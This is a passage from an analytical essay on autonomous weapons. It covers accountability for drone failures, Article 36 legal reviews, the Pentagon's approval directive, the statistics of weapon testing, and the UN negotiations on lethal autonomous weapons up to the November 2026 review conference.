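An attack drone carries its log on board when it explodes. A drone that costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars has little room or budget for the kind of heavy case that protects an airliner's flight recorder in a crash. A drone with a radio link could send its data back as it flies, but the owner of a drone without one may not even know what it hit.

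The owner can keep a copy of the software and mission file from before launch, which would show what the drone was supposed to do, but not what its camera saw or whether its position reading was false. The victims may have fragments of the drone but not the approved design. When the two sides are enemies, neither has enough evidence to run the test with the clean copy, and each has reasons not to share what it has.

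In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the computers of some drones used in the attacks because the drones had failed to explode and the computers were not encrypted. Published accounts of what they found mention terrain images and the kinds of target the drone could recognise, but no record of the flight. Without a flight record, it is hard to establish why a particular drone flew into a wall. If Russia encrypts the next version, that will protect the drone from copying and tampering, but it will also prevent investigators from reading what the drone was trained to attack.

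### Denial and escalation

A government that ordered an unlawful attack can blame a malfunction or a hacker. A government whose weapon really did malfunction will say the same thing, and may have no way to prove it. Suppose the victims' government thinks there is a 30% chance that an attack was deliberate. If the attacker would call it an accident in either case, hearing this should leave the estimate at 30%. Now suppose the attacker could produce a convincing flight log after 60% of real accidents, but could fake one after only 10% of deliberate attacks. Seeing such a log should lower the estimate to:

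(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

A drone that destroys its log takes away this chance to reassure the other side.

Iran accused the United States of shooting down Flight 655 on purpose. American investigators rejected the charge, and Washington apologised and promised to offer compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wrongly said that the *Vincennes* was in international waters, and the Pentagon at first withheld the fact that the ship had entered Iranian waters. False statements like the chairman's give an enemy good reason to doubt an honest account of intent. Thirty years later, Cox wrote that the Iranians still believed the attack was deliberate.

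Inquiries are also slow. The Pentagon approved its report on the *Vincennes* after nearly seven weeks, and the British summary on the Tornado came out 14 months after the crash. A government under attack may have to respond within hours. On March 2, 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US F-15Es were shot down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that suspicion had fallen on at least one jet from Kuwait, a friendly country, though Iran was the obvious suspect. All six American airmen survived and could describe what happened, but an autonomous drone has no crew to question.

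An attack can also make the next mistake more likely. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and Iraq called it an error. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The captain of the *Vincennes* was following those rules 14 months later when his ship shot down an Iranian airliner. If armies respond to unexplained drone attacks in the same way, they will give their own people and machines less time to recognise a harmless aircraft.

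A third party could exploit the confusion by diverting one country's weapon into another country, as Ukraine accuses Russia of doing with the drones that came down in the Baltic states. But uncertainty can also calm a crisis, because two governments that want to avoid a war can agree to call an attack an accident, even if one privately doubts it. The downing of Flight 655 did not start a war between the United States and Iran, and there is no well-documented case of an autonomous weapon's error starting one. The danger of war is greatest when the victims' government already expects an attack and thinks it will lose the chance to respond if it waits.

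### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who objects to autonomous targeting on grounds of respect, had earlier made a different argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, and asked who would be to blame. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody be responsible for wrongful deaths.
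2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that neither its designers nor its users control or can fully predict.
3. Blaming the designers is therefore unfair, especially if they warned that the weapon might choose wrongly.
4. Blaming the commander is unfair for the same reason, since the orders did not determine the choice.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer.
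6. Nobody is responsible, so using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who can act independently of a commander's control but is not fully responsible for the result.

The second premise does not fit today's weapons well. A drone trained to recognise propane tanks is not acting for reasons of its own when it dives at one. Its operators may not know which tank it will hit, but an artillery officer does not know exactly where each shell will land either. The officer is still responsible for deciding to fire, because unpredictability alone does not excuse people who chose to take the risk. Sparrow's argument applies better to a future machine that sets its own aims, and it becomes stronger as software becomes harder for its users to understand.

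Simpson and Müller, who defend some autonomous weapons, ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They say public authorities should regulate the weapon's design and manufacture. On this view, a death caused by a weapon that met a fair safety standard could be a tragedy for which nobody is to blame, like some deaths on well-built roads. Critics can reply that road users share the benefits of roads, while civilians under a foreign drone bear the risk without any benefit.

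Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew about or had reason to know about. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander directly for launching the weapon, but war crimes usually require intent or, in some courts, at least recklessness. A commander who carelessly trusted a bad test report might have acted with neither.

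Knowledge from earlier accidents narrows this gap. Before a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, a battery commander could plausibly say that nobody had warned the crew that the system might misclassify an aircraft as a missile. Afterwards, that excuse was much weaker. Good accident records therefore help establish who should have known about the risk when a similar accident happens.

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces even if no individual committed a crime, and it may have to pay compensation whether or not anyone establishes that a programmer or a commander was at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the victims of Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. But Sparrow could answer that compensation is not the same as blame, and the *Vincennes* case supports him. Central Command had issued an administrative censure,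 but the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn, according to a memo in the Department of Defense file, and the captain later received a medal. People made every important decision that day, so it is possible for no one to be held responsible even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

Product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, might apply to the companies that build these weapons, but it is weakest in war. When families of the Flight 655 victims sued the United States and the makers of Aegis, an American appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the claims arose from combat.

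### Responsibility for each kind of failure

If someone spoofed or hacked the weapon, that person is the obvious one to blame, but investigators first have to identify them and establish why they did it. Steering a drone into a school is different from sending false signals to protect a port. The weapon's owner may share the blame if it launched the weapon knowing that the navigation receiver accepted false signals.

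When a weapon malfunctions, attention shifts to the manufacturer and the people who maintained it. Their responsibility depends heavily on what they knew, as the South African case shows. If the manufacturer had learned of the earlier pin failure and kept quiet, it would bear much more responsibility than if the Lohatla accident had been the first such failure. After inspectors found ten guns with sheared pins, an officer who used those guns unrepaired could hardly have called a second accident unforeseeable.

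Responsibility for a mis-specified rule can be hard to trace, even though somebody wrote it and somebody approved it before the attack, because the decisions may be spread among many people. Engineers chose Patriot's broad missile criteria, the Army accepted them, trainers taught crews to trust the result, and commanders approved the rules of engagement. Each could say that the others should have caught the problem. Under American law, a contractor may also have a complete defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A malfunction can defeat this defence because the product did not meet its specifications, but a wrong rule that the government approved usually will not.

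Trained software makes it even harder to find the author of a rule. A drone may mistake a tractor for a tank because of a pattern that nobody wrote and that the engineers may be unable to identify afterwards. But people chose the training pictures, decided that the error rate was low enough, and sent the drone to an area where tractors were in use. Those decisions can be careless even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake.

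## Legal review, testing and proposed international limits

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In this legal review, reviewers are supposed to question choices such as the weapon's training pictures and accepted error rate before it goes into service.

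### What a legal review covers

Each state reviews its own weapons, and no outside body approves the result. The Protocol does not specify who should conduct the reviews or how. In Britain military lawyers do it, while Sweden uses a committee that includes technical and medical experts. The United States has not joined the Protocol but has reviewed weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. More than 170 states have joined, but only a minority have disclosed a regular review procedure, and they seldom publish their findings. A state that buys a drone abroad must also review it, which is difficult if the seller keeps the software secret. Turkey, which exports armed drones, told the UN expert group in September 2026 that nothing in the group's text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

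Reviewers of a rifle mainly ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular target. The law leaves the decision about whom to shoot to the soldier and the commander. An autonomous weapon's target profile already contains part of that decision, so reviewers have to examine the profile too. For the hypothetical drone that attacked a village bus, they would need to ask what its targeting rule does after the troops get off. Reviewers would probably approve the drone if the developers showed them only how accurately its camera detects rifles.

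Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. They don't have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. It is unclear whether this standard covers hacking. A drone's owner doesn't intend an enemy to spoof it, but spoofing is expected over Ukraine or the Baltic, so a competent review should cover it. But Article 36 doesn't mention interference, and a state that ignored interference could still claim to have carried out a review.

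Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. They might allow its use against warships on the open sea, for example, but not in a harbour. Such conditions protect people only if the officer planning the mission knows about them or the weapon enforces them.

### Software updates and learning after deployment

Article 36 dates from 1977, when the behaviour of most weapons was fixed at manufacture. It applies to "new" weapons, and lawyers generally accept that a modified weapon counts as new if the change affects what it does. With software, it is hard to know in advance whether a change will have that effect. Extending the bus rule from two hours to three changes only one number but puts more civilians at risk. Retraining a neural network can change every weight and still leave its mistakes much the same. Even a new list of radar signals, loaded as ordinary data before a flight, changes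 what an anti-radiation weapon will attack.

Under the UN experts' draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS), states should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This test is sensible because it depends on the effect of a change, not the amount of code, but an army would have to test an update to find out whether it needed a review. The experts never settled when and how states should review modified weapons. A week after they adopted their final report in September 2026, the American delegation said they had run out of time to agree on this, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France also listed it among the points that needed more work.

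Reviews also have to keep up with software changes during a war. If lawyers need three months for each version and the enemy repaints its lorries every week, the army will either fight with outdated software or skip the review. Lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance, such as retraining on new pictures of the same types of vehicle, provided the limits on area stay the same and each version passes the same tests. Adding a new type of target would still require a full review.

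Learning after deployment is harder to fit into this system. If 1,000 drones each adjust their own software after every mission, the army soon has 1,000 different weapons that its lawyers have not approved. The December draft would require that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a drone from enlarging its own search area, but it is less clear that it would stop one from changing how it identifies tanks. The simplest solution is to freeze the software during missions and retrain it at base. All the drones then run a single version that can be reviewed and tested, though they also share any flaw in it.

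### The Pentagon's approval procedure

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons adds a review by senior officials to the legal review. The procedure in the 2023 text, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026, has five main steps:

1. Officials decide whether the weapon needs the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons do not. Nor do operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, or weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.
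2. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
3. Testers check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further instructions.
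4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve the weapon again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Lawyers complete their review.
5. If the weapon's operating state later changes, for example through machine learning, testers must check it again.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, but one on an uncrewed vehicle must not select a new target when communications fail. Without this condition, the exemption could have created a large loophole for drones that lose their radio link. A drone that loses the lorry its pilot marked and locks on to the next similar one would need the review.

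The directive is unusually explicit about hacking. Developers must include cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. It also lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and supply-chain infiltration as possible causes of failure. But it sets no numerical standard, such as how long a weapon must withstand a skilled attacker.

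An "unintended engagement" is, roughly, the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, or force that causes unacceptable harm to civilians. This definition covers wrong rules as well as malfunctions, because the test is whether the result matches what people intended, not what the software specified. The drone that attacked the bus followed its specification, but under the directive the attack would still count as a failure that should be prevented.

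In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one. Congress requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the defence policy law for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. The director also belongs to the working group that advises on the senior review. The cut leaves fewer people outside the armed services to check claims that a weapon meets the directive's standards, which haven't changed, just as the Pentagon wants to buy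 many more drones.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of attacking wrongly in every trial. The chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this bound, that many trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attacks therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740.

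Less demanding standards require fewer trials. Showing that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than the hypothetical crews described earlier, who attacked the wrong target 3% of the time, takes 99 trials without a mistake. But a weapon with a true error rate of 1% has only a 37% chance of passing, so this test would usually reject a weapon that makes a third as many mistakes as the crews. To recognise good weapons as well as exclude bad ones, armies have to run more trials and allow some mistakes.

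It takes far fewer trials to detect a bad weapon than to confirm a reliable one. A weapon that failed once in 1,000 attacks would complete ten trials without a failure 99% of the time, so a wrongful attack in the first ten is strong evidence that the weapon's failure rate is higher than that.

A good overall test record can hide a dangerous weakness in a rare situation. If only 20 of the 3,000 trials involve a surrendering soldier, and the weapon wrongly attacks in none of them, the upper bound on its rate of wrongful attacks against surrendering soldiers is still about 14%. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 surrender trials with no wrongful attacks.

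Updates add to the testing burden because the existing results are for the version tested. An army that released a new version every month and restarted testing each time would need 100 clean trials a day. In practice, it would rely partly on earlier results and partly on simulation, which is reasonable only if the new version resembles the old one and the simulation is realistic.

Trials also have to be independent. Target-recognition software normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same recording, so replaying 30 recorded scenes 100 times each counts as 30 trials, not 3,000. That raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 10%.

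The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the missions. Suppose a drone makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 attacks on a desert test range, but one in five in markets. If 5% of its attacks take place in markets, these alone produce an overall error rate of 1%, ten times the upper limit suggested by the tests.

An enemy can break the same assumption deliberately. If one scene in a million makes the drone attack a civilian vehicle, 3,000 random trials have only about a 0.3% chance of including such a scene, but an enemy who finds one can recreate it every day. The failure rate then depends on how well the enemy searches, which random trials cannot measure. Even if a red team like the one DARPA is building under SABER searches for a week and finds no such scene, a better-informed enemy with a year to search might still find one.

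Testing cannot expose a wrong rule if the testers score the weapon against that rule, however many trials they run. The drone that attacked the bus would pass every trial scored against its written specification. To find the fault, somebody who knows the law and the commander's intent has to judge each attack separately. Engineers therefore need lawyers to decide which attacks should count as failures, and the lawyers need the test results because they cannot predict how the software will behave.

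### From guiding principles to draft rules

International rules could require reviews and tests like these, or prohibit some weapons however well they perform. In 2019 the states in the UN talks agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. These confirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another principle, like Article 36, says states must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.

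Under one of the 11 principles, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards such as cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. The principle shows that governments recognised the danger of hacking early, but a government could comply by discussing safeguards without adopting any.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe growing support for a two-tier approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restrict all others. The December 2025 draft followed this approach and would have banned the use of weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the types of target, duration, area and number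 of attacks. It also called for realistic testing, operator training and a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

The experts disagreed most about human control. The draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", leaves open how closely a person must supervise a particular weapon. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that existing law already implies such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance on how to obey the law, not a legal requirement in itself. A state that treats control as guidance can decide that a well-tested weapon needs less of it.

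The text lost some of its substance before its adoption in September 2026, including a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Armenia regretted that the text did not mention transfers, including the risk of weapons being diverted to others.

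Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from that final week, urged states to keep the assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. After the adoption, France said that the technical details of testing and limits on weapons that change their own mission parameters were missing or needed further discussion. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded last-minute deletions. Human Rights Watch nevertheless wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the result was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

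### The case for a treaty

The best-known proposed limits are the ICRC's, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC has also long wanted a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, which would cover many weapons that learn after deployment. It urged states to start negotiating a binding agreement in 2027. Human Rights Watch also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

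Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were written for human decisions and are too general for automated ones. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but it sets no limit on how long a drone may search a road before somebody has to check the road again. Without common rules, each government decides for itself, and Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Clearer rules would also help commanders and prosecutors, because it is easier to establish that someone broke a fixed limit, such as six hours, than that someone took too few precautions.

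A treaty might have some effect even if the largest military powers stayed out. States that joined could refuse to make or export the banned weapons or to use them in joint operations, and companies that made them might lose customers and investors. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the UN weapons convention, without waiting for every major power. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine ban because of the threat from Russia, and states could also leave a ban on autonomous weapons when they most wanted the weapons.

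Support for negotiations is broad, but the published counts measure different things.

| Date | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 states | Ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, without specifying a binding result |
| September 2026 | More than 70 states | Support for the experts' text as a basis for negotiations |
| October 29, 2026 | 163 in favour, 5 against, 9 abstentions | A UN committee vote calling for negotiations on "an instrument" |
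| November 2026 | 98 states | Supporting or open to a legally binding agreement |

The first count comes from Bruun and colleagues, and the second from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports the vote. The last count comes from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, as cited by the legal news site Jurist. An instrument can also be a set of voluntary guidelines, so the 163 states that voted in favour did not necessarily endorse a treaty. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

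### The American and Russian case against one

Russia argues that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons, that there is no convincing reason for preventive bans, and that governments should decide for themselves how to keep their weapons under human control. Hardly anyone disputes that existing law applies, but this doesn't show that the law is specific enough. Russia also told delegates in September 2026 that such weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia two months earlier does not support this claim. The claim resembles Arkin's, but without his condition that the weapons must first obey the law better than soldiers do.

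The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its delegation said in September that the experts still had to work out in more detail how the law applies, and it proposed specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This approach suits a fast-changing technology because guidelines are easier to revise than a treaty. Its defenders can also argue that states cannot easily verify each other's software, so a treaty might restrain only the states that intended to obey it.

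The difficulty of verifying compliance is a good reason not to rely on a treaty alone, but a weaker reason to reject one. States cannot inspect each other's proportionality judgments either, yet the proportionality rule gives them a standard for training soldiers and criticising violations. Voluntary guidelines would be at least as hard to verify. The stronger American argument is that negotiators haven't yet agreed on technical questions, such as when an update needs a new review, and a treaty that leaves those questions open might change little in practice.

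Other states share parts of this position. Turkey opposes using the experts' work as a step towards a binding agreement. India wants the discussions to continue without stigmatising new technology, and to take account of states' different security situations. France was willing to negotiate but said it would also work towards a weaker mandate if that was what everyone could accept.

### The review conference of November 2026

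The 128 parties to the UN weapons convention met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, to decide what to do with the experts' text. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They last adopted a new protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject, offered a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also ending with a draft protocol. Stop Killer Robots had called any mandate for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources".

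Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates argued over a handful of words until after 4 a.m. on Saturday. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, quotes a diplomat from a country that supports new laws, who said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

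The conference told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and to recommend at the end whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the decision a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The new mandate is a modest advance. States previously asked the experts for "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and have now asked for the instrument itself. But its nature is still undecided, and the United States or Russia can block a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The two years will be useful if the experts settle the technical questions, because states could then take the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, or adopt it as a separate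 treaty. Some former military officials already favour preparing for such a move. But South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could split them between several forums and deepen divisions.

### Which proposals address hacking and which address wrong rules

| Proposal | Hacking and deception | Wrong rules |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Only if reviewers treat interference as part of expected use | Yes, if they examine the target profile |
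| Pentagon directive | Yes, by requiring cybersecurity and tests against an adaptive enemy | Partly, through legal review and the concept of unintended engagements |
| Guiding principles of 2019 | They name the risk but set no standard | Only through the general duty to review weapons |
| UN draft of December 2025 | No specific clause | Yes, through limits on use and review of major changes |
| ICRC's bans and limits | Only by limiting the damage | Yes, by ruling out most of the hard cases |
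| Voluntary exchanges of practice | Neither required nor excluded | Neither required nor excluded |

The ICRC's proposals would do much more to prevent harm from wrong rules than from interference. A weapon restricted to attacking tanks could still strike a village if spoofing moved its search area there and it mistook a decoy for a tank. Limits on area and duration would reduce the harm, but an intruder who can alter the software may also be able to alter those limits. Physical limits, such as a small battery that restricts operating time, are safer because an intruder cannot remove them by changing the software.

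The Pentagon's directive has the strongest provisions on hacking, but it doesn't forbid any type of target. Protection against wrong rules therefore depends on the officials and lawyers who review each weapon. They could approve a secure, well-tested drone with a target profile that the ICRC would ban.

The UN draft comes closest to the ICRC's approach, but it omits the 2019 principle on hacking. Neither the chair nor France mentioned hacking in their September summaries of the adopted version, although the "risk mitigation measures" both described could cover it. A binding duty to protect weapons against interference should be easier to agree on than a ban on targeting people, because Russia and the United States both accepted the principle in 2019 and the Pentagon already requires such protection from its developers. The duty would improve on the principle only if it included a requirement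 that reviewers can check, such as that a weapon must stop attacking when its navigation sources give conflicting positions.
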